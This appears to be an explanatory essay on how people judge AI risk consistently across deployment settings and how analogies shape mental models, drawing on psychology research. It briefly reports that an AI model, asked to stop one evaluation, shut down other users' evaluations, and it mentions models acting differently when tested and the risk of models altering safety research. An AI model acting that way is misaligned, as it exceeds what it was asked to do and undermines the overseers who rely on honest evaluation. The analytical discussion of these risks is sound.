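# Consistency and analogy in judgements of AI risk

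## What consistent judgement of AI risk requires

A judgement of AI risk is an estimate of how likely an AI system is to cause harm and how bad that harm would be. Members of the public make such judgements when they answer surveys, regulators when they write rules, forecasters when they estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and developers when they decide whether to release a system. AI is new enough that few of them can work from a long record of accidents, so people often reason from technologies they already know. The resulting judgements can be false, or they can conflict with other judgements the same person makes. Conflicts are easier to find because people can compare judgements without waiting for a disaster.

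### One model in four settings

A general-purpose model can write, program and answer questions without having been built for any single job. Suppose a shop uses one as a chatbot to answer customers' questions about deliveries, an employer uses the same model to screen job applications, and a power company lets it control part of an electricity grid. Its developer also uses it internally as a research agent, which writes code and carries out experiments over many steps with little supervision. Somebody might rate the risk as low for the shop, moderate for the employer and high for the grid, and be unsure about the research agent. These ratings can be consistent even though the model is the same in all four cases.

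It is not necessarily inconsistent to accept a model in a shop but reject the same model for controlling a power grid. In the simplest calculation, risk is the chance of a failure multiplied by the harm it does. Suppose, for illustration, that the model gets one decision in a thousand wrong wherever it works. If a wrong answer costs the shop £20 and a wrong switching command costs a region £2 million, the expected loss per decision is 2 pence in the shop and £2,000 on the grid. For this reason, *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, recommends scoring impact and likelihood separately, each on a five-point scale. It gives the example of a hallucination, a false statement that a model makes up, which may be tolerable in marketing copy but is unacceptable in a legal context.

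Developers already write different rules for different uses of the same models. In OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force from 20 November, the company that makes ChatGPT forbids customers to automate high-stakes actions without human review in areas that include employment and critical infrastructure. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which covers the Claude models, has a further set of controls for high-risk physical actions. A qualified person must be able to stop the equipment at any time, and something other than the model must enforce operating limits on quantities such as voltage and energy output. A shop's delivery chatbot needs nothing of the kind. (The EU's AI Act likewise assigns legal risk classes partly by use.)

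As the research agent shows, ratings can also differ without conflict because they may concern different sorts of harm. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company used heavily for its own coding and offered to only a small set of customers. It covers the risk that a model with wide access inside an organisation might tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic left honest mistakes and deliberate misuse out of the assessment, and rated the remaining risk as very low but higher than for previous models. A rating for a hiring screen is mostly about honest mistakes, so the two ratings could hardly contradict each other.

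A difference between two risk judgements is a *warranted difference* when a relevant difference between the cases explains it. Any two cases differ somehow, so the explanation also has to hold in other cases. If an assessor lowers the rating of the hiring screen because a person reviews each decision, then human review should also lower the rating of the grid controller, or the assessor should be able to explain why it doesn't. A good explanation might be that a grid operator may have only seconds to overrule the model, while a recruiter has days.

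### The terms of the comparison

The AI systems in the four examples have the same *capability level* but different *deployment settings*. A system's capability level is how difficult or dangerous a task it can complete, regardless of what anyone uses it for. Its deployment setting is the use, users, access and safeguards with which it operates.

Several recent proposals for governing AI assess a system's autonomy or permissions separately from other factors. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) uses one scale for what an agent can do and another for how much autonomy its owner allows it, and describes two deployed applications that each run one level below the agent's upper bound. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) grades autonomy from 0, where a system only responds to prompts, to 4, where it can acquire resources, create further agents or modify its own deployment.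 It argues that two equally capable systems can pose very different risks if their autonomy differs. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) separates a system's environment and use case from its permissions, and expects tighter permissions to reduce risk, all else being equal. These frameworks give reasons to expect the setting to affect risk, but they don't measure the effect and are much less help in estimating its size.

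A capability test in one setting does not establish the risk in another. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), standard tests miss risks that arise when people put general-purpose AI to new uses, because test conditions differ from real ones. Models are also increasingly likely to recognise that they are being tested and to behave differently when they do.

A *mental model* is a person's internal picture of how something works, which they use to predict what it will do. For example, someone who pictures AI as a very large lookup table will expect it to fail on unfamiliar questions, while someone who pictures it as an ambitious employee will worry about what it does unobserved. An *analogy* is a comparison that carries relations from a familiar case, the source, to a less familiar one, the target. Comparing the hiring screen to a prejudiced recruiter carries over the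 relation between past experience and unfair rejection, along with the remedy of checking the rejections. Psychologists explain this process with structure-mapping theory. An analogy can supply part of a mental model, but a person can also use several analogies for AI without connecting them.

### Coherence, accuracy and uniformity

A set of judgements is *coherent* if they can all be held together without breaking a stated rule. Coherent judgements need not be true. *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), by the psychologists Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, gives an example. A person who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and gives a 1% probability to the claim that it does, has coherent beliefs that are badly wrong. A similar view in the South African government led to an estimated 330,000 deaths. Another person gives 99.9% to the claim that HIV causes AIDS and 1% to the claim that it doesn't.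 These probabilities break the rules because they add up to 100.9%, but they are far closer to the evidence and would have led to treatment.

Arkes and his co-authors doubt that people usually lose much by violating coherence. In theory, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will keep paying to swap one for the next, but they found no demonstration of this in 107 articles. They also reviewed 1,036 articles from searches on preference reversals, where a person chooses one lottery but puts a higher price on another. Only four tested whether reversals left people worse off. In one of those experiments, reversals fell from 33% to below 5% after nine rounds in which the experimenters exploited them.

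This is a serious challenge to anyone who treats coherence as the whole of good judgement, but it transfers only partly to AI risk. The participants in that experiment improved because they lost money immediately and repeatedly. Nobody who misjudges the chance of a grid failure gets nine quick rounds of correction. There is also some evidence that coherence is linked to accuracy. Collins, Mandel and colleagues, in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, cite earlier research in which giving more weight to coherent judges made combined probability estimates more accurate. Incoherence is perhaps best taken as a warning. If two judgements cannot both be right, at least one needs another look, even if the conflict doesn't reveal which.

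A coherent assessor changes a risk rating when, and only when, something relevant has changed. A person who rated every AI system in every setting as "high risk" would be uniform but would be ignoring most of what matters. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) makes a related point about the risk attitudes that language models themselves display when they make choices. Consistency across contexts may not be desirable there if different contexts call for different attitudes, although stability seems more generally desirable.

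### Four tests

Four rules make this precise enough to check:

1. Rewording a case should not change its rating.
2. With use, safeguards and reliability fixed, more dangerous capability should not lower the risk of misuse.
3. With all else fixed, wider access should not lower the risk of misuse.
4. Probabilities should obey the probability rules.

The rewording rule comes from research on choice. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) argued that rational preferences should not reverse when only the description changes, and showed that people's preferences do reverse in choices about money and human lives. For AI, "the controller acts correctly in 98 cases out of 100" and "the controller acts wrongly in 2 cases out of 100" should receive the same rating. The rule applies only when the descriptions are equivalent. "An AI system" and "an AI system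 that engineers have tested for a year" describe different cases, so different ratings would be warranted.

Ratings in words make this rule hard to apply. In April 2026, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Mythos Preview "very low". In June, the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, described the risk as *remaining* "low". In September, the summary of the *System Card* (2026) for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reported a change from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Changing a rating in response to new evidence is not incoherent, but it is hard to tell from the three summaries alone whether the June wording marked a different level of risk or a looser choice of words.

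For the rules on capability and access it helps to write the risk of misuse as a product:

misuse risk = *n* × *a* × *s* × *h*

Here *n* is the number of people who can reach the system, *a* the share of them who try to do harm with it, *s* the chance that an attempt succeeds despite the safeguards, and *h* the average harm from a success. More dangerous capability, such as greater skill at breaking into computers, can raise *s* or *h* but gives no reason for either to fall. Wider access adds people without removing any, so it cannot reduce *n* × *a*, the number of people who try to do harm, even if nearly all the newcomers are harmless.

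The conditions in these rules matter. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, the numbers that fix a model's behaviour after training. Anthropic gave the public only Fable 5, whose safeguards hand cybersecurity requests over to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so it performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks. An assessor who saw no rise in the public's ability to misuse Claude for hacking would not be breaking the capability rule, because the safeguards had changed along with the model. A claim that one model is "more capable" than another must also specify a domain. In outside testing reported in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview (April 2026), the model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert over ten hours, but failed on a simulation of operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. The first result alone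 would be a poor guide to what an attacker could do to a power station.

One good objection is that wider access also helps defenders. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and gave priority to partners who would use it to secure their own software. If those partners repair enough flaws, attacks might succeed less often. That would lower *s*, so all else would no longer be fixed. Someone can therefore coherently expect wider access to reduce harm on balance, provided that they attribute the reduction to better defence and are willing to say how large it is. Anthropic noted in June that general release of Fable 5 opened "new pathways from which harm could arise", but kept its overall rating of alignment risk at "low". This need not break the rule, because a small increase can leave the risk in the same broad category.

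The probability rules apply wherever people give numbers. An event must be at least as probable as that event combined with another. A blackout caused by an AI controller must therefore be at least as likely as a blackout caused by an AI controller during a cyberattack, although the longer story may be easier to imagine. Arkes and his co-authors report that most people break this rule for some selected contents. The probability rules also limit totals. If a research agent could cause disaster by any of six routes, each with a probability of 1%, the probability of disaster by at least one of them lies between 1% and 6%. An assessor who accepts the six figures but puts the total at 0.5% or 20% is being inconsistent, whatever the facts about AI.

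All four rules are minimum conditions. Someone who gives every system the same rating satisfies the first three, which only forbid changes in the wrong direction. People are also likely to follow the rules better when asked in some ways than in others. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, found that people respect both invariance to description and dominance when these rules obviously apply, but often break them otherwise. Dominance is the principle that an option at least as good as another in every respect, and better in one, should be preferred. The rules on capability and access rest on the same idea. An assessor will probably rank the misuse risk of a stronger and a weaker model correctly when seeing them side by side, but may not when rating them a month apart in different settings.

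### When a more capable system is safer

The capability rule covers only misuse, and extending it to risk in general would be a mistake. A better model may reject fewer qualified applicants or send fewer wrong commands to the grid. Its accident risk then falls while its misuse risk rises, so the total risk may rise or fall. Suppose, in invented units of harm, that a new model cuts accidents from 8 to 3 and doubles the harm from misuse. In a hiring office, where few people can misuse it, misuse might rise from 1 to 2, and the total would fall from 9 to 5. In an unrestricted public release, misuse might rise from 10 to 20, and the total would rise from 18 to 23. It is therefore consistent to call the new model safer in the hiring office and more dangerous in the public release.

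A system that makes fewer mistakes per task may not cause fewer accidents, because people give better systems harder tasks. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model to date, meaning roughly that its behaviour best matched what the company intended, but also as the one that likely posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to a seasoned mountaineering guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because clients hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs and can follow them to more dangerous places. Anthropic gave three reasons why the comparison fits: a more capable model can do more damage when it goes wrong, its work is often harder for users to follow, and people are tempted to supervise it less because it is useful.

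The analogy shows that the two claims are compatible, but not that the extra exposure outweighs the extra care. That depends on how people use the model, and the evidence here is the developer's account of its own product. In at least one case, though, greater access did make a mistake possible. When a researcher asked an earlier version of the model to stop one evaluation, it shut down all similar evaluations that other users were running.

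### Two hypotheses

People could arrive at different ratings for the four settings in two ways. On one hypothesis, a person applies a single mental model of AI to every setting. They might think of AI as a skilled but unreliable assistant, and rate each setting by asking what such an assistant could damage and who would catch the error. On the other hypothesis, the person uses a separate analogy for each setting and never compares the four. They think of the chatbot as a shop clerk, the hiring screen as a prejudiced recruiter, the grid controller as an autopilot and the research agent as a disloyal employee.

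The ratings alone cannot show which hypothesis is right, since both allow them to differ. Neither hypothesis guarantees coherence or accuracy, because a single mental model of AI can be wrong in every case and separate analogies may happen to agree. The hypotheses differ in how they predict the ratings will change when a person learns something new. Suppose a person learns that the AI model conceals some of its errors. If they have one mental model of AI, this should affect all four ratings, by amounts that depend on the stakes and the safeguards. If they rely on separate analogies, it may make them more worried about the research agent, because concealment fits their picture of a disloyal employee, but not about the grid controller, because they compare it to an autopilot and don't think of autopilots as hiding things.

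## How people understand a new technology through analogies

Psychologists divide reasoning by analogy into retrieval, mapping, inference and evaluation, and people can go wrong at any of these steps. Someone who compares an AI grid controller to an autopilot probably doesn't notice the steps. In retrieval, they think of autopilots rather than, say, thermostats or trainee engineers. In mapping, they match the controller to the autopilot, the grid to the aircraft and the grid operator to the pilot. In inference, they conclude that the operator can take over in an emergency, because a pilot can. In evaluation, which they may skip, they check whether this is true of the grid.

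### Retrieving a source

The best-known experiments on retrieval use a medical puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. A strong ray would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in its path, while a weak ray would harm neither. One good answer, which few people think of unaided, is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they reach full strength only where they meet.

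Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave some people a story with the same solution. A general wants to capture a fortress, but the enemy has mined the roads so that only small groups can pass. He divides his army and sends small groups down different roads at the same time. All ten students who were told to use this story as a hint proposed converging rays, while none of the ten students who had no story did.

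Students solved the puzzle far less often when nobody mentioned the connection. In a later experiment, students memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones, supposedly as a test of recall, and then tried the medical puzzle. When the instructions said that one of the stories might help, 11 out of 12 students found the solution. Without that sentence only 3 out of 15 did, and two of those three gave an incomplete version and said they had not considered using the stories. Both groups had recalled the fortress story about equally well, so forgetting cannot explain the gap. When a further experiment left out the irrelevant stories, 43% of students found the solution before any hint, and 76% had found it by the end.

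According to Pedone (2001), about 10% of people in Gick and Holyoak's 1980 and 1983 experiments solved the puzzle without a story, about 30% solved it after reading one, and roughly another 50% solved it after a hint. Bauernschmidt later replicated the benefit of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*. So most people could use the analogy, but many didn't think of it without a hint, even though they had it in memory.

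One likely reason is that a general with an army does not look like a doctor with a ray machine, even though both must concentrate a divided force. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, separated what brings an earlier case to mind from what makes a comparison seem sound. They expected soundness to depend on the relations that two cases share. But Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), in *Reviving inert knowledge*, conclude from the 1993 study and others that people are mostly reminded of earlier cases by surface similarities, such as similar characters and settings, although they sometimes retrieve a case by its relations alone.

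Gentner (2025), in the encyclopedia article *Analogy*, lists retrieval by surface features among the main generalisations from this research, but notes that other psychologists later disputed them. The radiation experiments also tested an unusual kind of memory, because the students had been given the fortress story minutes earlier in what looked like a separate task. People may find useful analogies more easily among cases that they know well or care about.

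If surface features do guide which analogies people recall, the first comparison they make for an AI system may depend more on its appearance than on its risks. A chatbot that writes polite sentences in the first person will probably remind users of a person. The same model inside a grid controller with a panel of dials may remind them of industrial machinery. Surveys of AI metaphors record which comparisons people make, but it is harder to find out what prompted them.

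### Matching the relations

Once a person has a source in mind, they must decide which parts of it apply. *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) proposes rules for this step. It divides knowledge of a domain into objects, attributes and relations. An attribute describes one object, as in "the sun is yellow". A relation connects two or more objects, as in "the sun attracts the planet". Higher-order relations connect other relations, as in "the sun's attraction *causes* the planet to revolve around it".

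Take the comparison of an atom to the solar system. It pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planets with the electrons. The theory then has three rules:

1. Discard the attributes. Nobody concludes that the nucleus is yellow.
2. Try to keep the relations. The electron revolves around the nucleus as the planet revolves around the sun.
3. Prefer relations that belong to a connected system. Gentner calls this the systematicity principle.

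Suppose objects *b*₁ and *b*₂ in the source correspond to *t*₁ and *t*₂ in the target. A relation R(*b*₁, *b*₂) then yields the candidate conclusion R(*t*₁, *t*₂), but an attribute A(*b*₁) does not yield A(*t*₁).

The systematicity principle explains why people keep some relations and drop others. The sun is hotter and more massive than a planet. Only mass is part of the system of forces that makes one body revolve around the other, so people carry over "more massive than" and drop "hotter than". The principle also predicts that people will prefer causal relations to static descriptions. Gentner's example is the analogy "heat is like water", applied to a warm house in winter. Someone might know that a vessel of water has a lid on top and that a puncture causes the water to flow out. The second fact is causal, so it should carry over more readily, and it suggests that heat will escape through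 a gap.

Comparisons also differ in whether two things share features, relations or both. Another star with planets shares both with our solar system, so it is literally similar. An atom shares the relations but few of the features, so the comparison is an analogy. A sunflower shares only features with the sun, so comparing them is little help in understanding astronomy. Gentner suspected that the comparisons people find most easily are often the least useful for explanation. A literally similar case comes to mind quickly but has so much in common with the target that it is hard to tell which similarities matter.

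Some evidence supports the theory. Gentner reports studies in which people wrote what comparisons such as "a cigarette is like a time bomb" meant, and judges classified each statement as an attribute or a relation. People wrote more relations than attributes when they interpreted comparisons, but not when they described objects. They also rated an analogy as more apt when they had written more relational information about it.

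Gick and Holyoak tested this in a different way, by writing a second story about the general in which he has to put on a parade that the whole country can see. The story keeps the fortress, the roads and the divided army but has no mines and nothing to conquer, so the general's problem no longer matches the doctor's. Among students given a hint to use the story, 76% of those who read the attack version proposed converging rays, at least in part, compared with 49% of those who read the parade version. Only 8% of students who read no story did so. The surface details were nearly the same in both versions, so the difference between them must come largely from the relations.

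Attributes and relations are not always easy to tell apart, which is a more awkward problem for the theory. For example, "the star is large" seems to describe an attribute, but it means "larger than a typical star", which is a relation. Gentner answers that only relations between objects within the domain should count, and that the analysis has to follow how people think about a case rather than what is logically possible. That seems reasonable, but psychologists then have to know how a person pictures the source before they can predict what that person will carry over.

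### Carrying conclusions over

People might use the language of an analogy without reasoning from it. Someone can say that electricity "flows" and never think about water. Gentner and Gentner (1983), in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, tested whether people reason from such analogies with electrical problems on which two common analogies should lead to different mistakes.

In the water model, current is water flowing through pipes, a battery is a raised tank or a pump, and a resistor, a component that impedes current, is a narrow stretch of pipe. In the moving-crowd model, current is a crowd moving quickly along a corridor and a resistor is a gate. Both models make it easy to see that flow increases with push and decreases with obstruction. To find where the models differ, Gentner and Gentner asked what happens when a circuit has two batteries or two resistors, connected either in series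 (one after the other) or in parallel (side by side).

| Circuit | Current, compared with one battery and one resistor | Model that should help |
|---|---|---|
| Two batteries in series | Greater | Either |
| Two batteries in parallel | The same | Water: two tanks at the same height give no more pressure than one |
| Two resistors in series | Less | Either |
| Two resistors in parallel | Greater | Crowd: two gates side by side let twice as many people through |

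People find parallel circuits hard to reason about. Someone who thinks of a resistor as an obstacle in a pipe tends to conclude that two obstacles must reduce the flow, however they are arranged. One interviewee made this mistake with the water model. When the experimenter suggested thinking about a crowd instead, the interviewee quickly worked out that a second gate would let more people through.

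In the first experiment, students answered the circuit questions and then reported how they had pictured electricity. Those who had consistently thought of water did better on batteries than on resistors, and those who had consistently thought of moving objects did better on resistors, as one would expect if people reason from their analogies. The evidence is thin, though. Of 36 students, the main analysis included only seven who thought of water and eight who thought of moving objects. Gentner and Gentner report *F*(1, 13) = 4.53 as significant at the 5% level, but the standard cut-off is 4.67. They also excluded students who switched between models, and such switching would fit the "knowledge in pieces" view that beginners have many loosely connected ideas rather than one theory.

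In the second experiment, 18 people were taught the models, which removes the worry that students who favour one analogy also differ in other ways. One group learned about crowds of mice urged on by a loudspeaker, and two groups learned versions of the water model. For two resistors in parallel, the mouse group answered that the current would be at least as high as with one resistor 93% of the time, compared with 63% for the water groups. On a stricter measure, which counted only answers that the current would be higher, the difference was in the same direction but not significant.

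The prediction about batteries failed. The group that learned about water tanks did no better on parallel batteries than the others. Gentner and Gentner looked for the reason in a separate set of questions about water itself, and found that the tank group had answered only 35% of those correctly. Most of them did not know that two tanks side by side give the same pressure as one, so they had nothing correct to carry over. (The lesson had also been short, a single page, and some people may never have adopted the model.)

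When people compare a new technology to a familiar one, they can carry over mistakes about the familiar one as easily as knowledge of it. Two people may both compare a grid controller to an autopilot and reach opposite conclusions about its risk, because one believes that autopilots fly the aircraft unattended and the other knows that pilots monitor them. Knowing which analogy someone uses is not enough to predict how they will judge the risk.

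### Checking, or failing to check

The rules of structure-mapping depend on the form of a person's knowledge, not on whether a conclusion is true. Gentner regards this as necessary because people would learn nothing from an analogy that could convey only what they already found plausible. The mapping therefore produces candidate conclusions, which people still have to compare with what they know about the target.

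People don't always use analogies carefully. In another version of Gick and Holyoak's story, the general digs a tunnel under the mines. The obvious medical counterpart is to cut a path to the tumour, but the puzzle rules out an operation. Eight of the ten students who read the tunnel story proposed this kind of operation anyway, compared with 43% of the students in the other conditions. The count of eight probably overstates how many were misled, because the experimenters included even suggestions that students later rejected. One student did notice that the army could pass beneath the mines because they lay near the surface, whereas healthy tissue surrounded the tumour on all sides.

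A good analogy can also narrow the search for other answers. Students given no story offered an average of 2.12 solutions besides the converging rays, compared with 1.17 for students given the attack story. About 28% of those given no story suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with 2% of those given the attack story. This hardly matters for a puzzle with one good solution, but it might for a new technology, because someone who has found one convincing comparison may stop looking for risks that it leaves out.

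Experience does not necessarily correct a bad model. Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, interviewed Americans about how they set their thermostats and found two theories. According to the feedback theory, which is broadly correct, a thermostat senses the temperature and switches the heating on or off to keep it near the chosen setting. According to the valve theory, the dial controls how much heat comes out, like the knob on a gas cooker. Kempton estimated that between 25% and 50% of Americans held the valve theory.

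Suppose a room is at 15°C, and someone who wants it at 20°C turns the dial to 25°C to warm it faster. If the furnace is either on or off, the room reaches 20°C at the same time as it would with the dial set to 20°C, and then gets too hot unless the person turns the dial back. The valve theory is wrong here, but the error is easy to miss because both theories predict that the room will get warmer when the person turns the dial up.

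In other cases the valve theory leads people to make a good choice for the wrong reason. Someone who holds it will turn the dial down at night, expecting a smaller opening to burn less fuel. The house does use less fuel, but this is because a cooler house loses heat more slowly. Kempton concluded that the theory "may be highly functional" in everyday use, but added that researchers needed more data on how it guides behaviour in real homes.

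Later British research partly supports this. *Case studies of mental models in home heat control* also found that householders had distinct and inaccurate mental models of heating systems. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* tracked radiator settings in 47 flats for a year and found that about a quarter of households hardly touched the controls. People who never adjust a device have little chance to discover that they misunderstand it.

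A user who pictures a chatbot as a librarian looking things up may get sensible answers to most everyday questions. The analogy fails when the chatbot invents a book, and even then the user may not notice. Success with everyday questions is therefore weak evidence that someone's mental model will hold when the stakes are higher.

People might look for errors if they knew how little they understood. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate their understanding of devices such as sewing machines and crossbows. When people then had to explain in detail how a device works and rate themselves again, their ratings fell. Rozenblit and Keil call this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) notes that adults judge their knowledge of facts, procedures and stories much more accurately, so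 the illusion is not just general overconfidence.

That contrast matters for technology because using a device mostly involves following a procedure. A person can know how to get a useful letter out of a chatbot and have almost no idea why it sometimes makes things up, and it would be natural to mistake one kind of knowledge for the other. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, describes lay explanations in general as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, and adds that professional scientists may not be so different. Asking people to explain, step by step, how an AI system would fail may therefore test their judgement better than asking how confident they are in it.

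### A worked example: "a language model is like an employee"

The rules of structure-mapping can show what an AI analogy conveys. A language model is the kind of system behind chatbots, which produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Somebody who compares one to an employee will discard most of the attributes. Nobody infers that the model has a pension or a journey to work. The relations that carry over might include these:

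- A manager assigns a task in ordinary words, so a user can do the same with a model.
- An employee may misunderstand the task, so the user should explain its purpose.
- An employee can damage whatever they have access to, so the firm should limit what the model can reach.
- A manager checks a new employee closely and relaxes as good work accumulates, so the user should treat a model in the same way.
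- An employee who breaks the rules can lose their job, and this makes them careful, so a model also has a reason to be careful.

Much of this is sensible. But some of the relations depend on facts about employees that are so familiar that people rarely mention them.

The analogy between AI models and employees is imperfect because each employee is a separate person, while a firm can run many copies of the same model, which tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of 100 employees has a 1% chance of misreading an unusual order. If their mistakes are independent, one of them will misread it on average, and the chance that ten or more do so is less than one in a million. With 100 copies of a model that always err together, the average is still one misreading, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 get it wrong. Real copies fall somewhere in between, because they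 receive different inputs and usually choose their words partly at random. Their similarity also makes testing more informative, since a firm can learn far more about the other 99 copies by testing one than it can about 99 employees by testing one of their colleagues.

A model's speed undermines the advice to check its work. If a manager needs three minutes to read a letter, checking an employee who writes 20 letters a day takes an hour. Checking a model that writes 2,000 a day would take 100 hours. The manager then has to read a sample, rely on automatic checks, or slow the model down, and the analogy with an employee is little help in choosing among these.

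The analogy with an employee fails more completely for accountability. A firm can stop using a model, but the model has no salary or career to lose and cannot pay compensation. A customer who suffers a loss has to pursue the firm that used the model or the company that built it. The model's lack of anything to lose also affects the advice to relax oversight as good work accumulates. A manager trusts an experienced employee partly because of their record and partly because they would lose a lot by abusing that trust. A model has only the record, which may be a poor guide to how it will handle a new kind of task. The systematicity principle suggests that people will still tend to carry sanctions, care and trust over to models together, because the three are causally connected in employees.

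The advice to limit access still holds despite all of these failures, because what a worker can damage depends on what they can reach, and the same is true of a model. If anything, the case is stronger for a model than for an employee, because many fast copies with the same access can do more damage before anyone intervenes.

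## Whether the analogies join into one coherent model

Someone who compares a chatbot to a librarian and a grid controller to an autopilot may base both comparisons on one picture of AI, or may never have connected them. Psychologists have argued for decades over a similar question about how people understand physics. People who have never studied mechanics still have ideas about why a thrown ball slows down or a heavy stone is hard to move. Some researchers think these ideas form something like a theory, while others think they are a large collection of separate rules of thumb.

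Researchers in this field usually call a person's ideas "coherent" if the person explains many situations with the same few ideas. Someone's judgements can agree with each other without this, since a person with dozens of unconnected ideas may never contradict themselves. "Consistent" is therefore a better word for what the experiments on force measured.

### Framework theories and knowledge in pieces

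Stella Vosniadou, who studies how children learn science, argues that children have a *framework theory* of the physical world, a small set of assumptions they rarely notice making, such as that unsupported things fall and that space has a fixed up and down. She and William Brewer studied how children picture the earth. diSessa, Gillespie and Esterly (2004), in *Coherence versus fragmentation in the development of the concept of force*, give the example of a child who thinks people live on top of a pancake-shaped planet. The picture is wrong, but it makes sense if you assume that people on the underside would fall off. In her studies, Vosniadou has typically found about half a dozen such models per topic, and almost no child held more than one.

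Andrea diSessa has a rival theory, *knowledge in pieces*, in which intuitive physics consists largely of hundreds or thousands of small explanatory elements called phenomenological primitives, or p-prims. One is that more effort produces more result. People feel no need to explain a p-prim further, and different situations bring different ones to mind. Somebody may use one for pushing a box and another for spinning a wheel, without noticing that physics treats the two alike. Each p-prim is fairly stable, and people use some of them very widely, but no short description covers them all.

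Earlier studies support both theories. diSessa and his co-authors cite research on evolutionary biology, using Vosniadou's methods, in which roughly 80% of participants relied on one consistent framework. Blown and Bryce, in *Conceptual Coherence Revealed in Multi-Modal Representations of Astronomy Knowledge*, also found consistent ideas among young people in China and New Zealand, and rejected knowledge in pieces. By contrast, when Michael Ranney asked people to predict the path of a pendulum bob that comes loose in mid-swing and of a trapeze artist who lets go, only 20% gave matching predictions. Recognising the analogy evidently did not guarantee that people would use it, since only 31% of the paths they drew were the same even when they said that the two situations were fundamentally similar.

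The work closest to AI in this older literature concerns computer users. O'Malley and Draper argued in 1992 that users have only fragments of a model, because they can watch what the computer does next and don't need a complete account of how it works. This is plausible, but diSessa and colleagues note that O'Malley and Draper gave no focused evidence for it.

### Two studies of force

Ioannides and Vosniadou, in *The Changing Meanings of Force* (2002), interviewed 105 pupils at one school in Thessaloniki. They showed each pupil drawings of stones and balloons lying on the ground, standing on a hill, falling, flying after a throw, or resisting somebody's push. For each drawing, they asked whether there was a force on the object, and why.

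They then sorted each pupil's answers to each group of questions into categories, such as "there is a force on the big stone only, because it is heavy", and compared these categories with the pattern expected from someone with a single meaning of "force". Many of the youngest pupils thought of force as something inside heavy objects. Older pupils tended to think that an object acquires a force when someone throws or pushes it, and loses the force when it stops. Most of the oldest had added gravity, or pushes and pulls, to this idea.

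diSessa and colleagues put many of the same questions to 30 American children. They turned every question into a comparison between two situations, and alternated between asking about a "force" and a "push or pull". They didn't code the children's explanations, which should have made it easier for a child to count as consistent, because there was less that could fail to match.

| | Ioannides and Vosniadou | diSessa and colleagues |
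|---|---|---|
| Participants | 105 Greek pupils, with mean ages from about 5 to 15 | 30 American children, with mean ages from about 5 to 16 |
| Questions | 27 | 10 sets, each with two situations and a comparison |
| Basis of the coding | Answers and explanations | Whether there was a force, where it came from and which was larger |
| Matched one meaning throughout | 93 of 105 (89%) | 5 of 30 (17%) |
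| Matched with up to two misses in ten | Not reported | 10 of 21 (48%), without preschoolers |

The gap surprised diSessa and his co-authors, who checked their coding and found no error. The phrase "push or pull" was probably not responsible, since only 2 of the 21 older children changed their answer when asked about a large rock on the ground using both wordings. Removing the extra comparisons also made almost no difference. Several possible causes remained, including the pace of the interviews, what the children had learned at school, and the Greek word for force, *dynamis*, which also suggests strength or power.

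### How the coding affects the answer

The Greek result depends heavily on which combinations of ideas count as one meaning. Ioannides and Vosniadou began with four core meanings, but no pupil used gravity alone throughout, so they added combinations. A pupil who explained stationary objects by their weight and moving objects by their motion still counted as consistent, because the explanation changed in a regular way. In the counts that diSessa and colleagues reproduce, 30 of the 105 pupils (29%) fitted a single core meaning and another 63 fitted a combination or variation. If both groups count as consistent, the share rises to 89%.

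Counting combinations can be reasonable. For example, it makes sense for a person to judge a chatbot by whether its answers are true and a grid controller by whether it keeps the lights on. But researchers who add combinations after seeing people's answers will find it easier to fit those answers.

The American figure of 5 out of 30 has a different weakness, because a child with one clear theory can still give a careless answer. If such a child slips at random on one question set in ten, the chance of matching on all ten sets is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, while the chance of matching on at least eight is about 93%. In this experiment, four of the 21 older children did change their answer when the interviewer later repeated an identical question.

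Allowing two misses is fairer, and diSessa and colleagues also excluded the preschoolers, some of whom seemed to be playing a game (one explanation for the forces was "little lobsters"). Even with both changes, only 10 of the remaining 21 children matched a meaning, far fewer than one would expect if nearly all had a single theory and slipped occasionally. Nine of the ten fell into the category "gravity and other", which required little more than mentioning gravity in every case.

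### How the range of situations affects the answer

A child may look consistent because the interviewer has asked about only a narrow range of situations. diSessa and colleagues therefore gave the same participants further problems, this time with real objects. In one pair of problems, a ball moved in a circle either on the end of a string or inside a circular tube. The two cases are alike in Newtonian mechanics, but 12 of the 18 older children who answered said the forces differed.

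In another task, two blocks of different sizes leaned against each other. Of 19 older children, 13 changed their view of the forces depending on which block was leaning on the other. Eight of the 19 were in the "gravity and other" group and had seemed to share one meaning of force, but they gave seven different patterns of answers.

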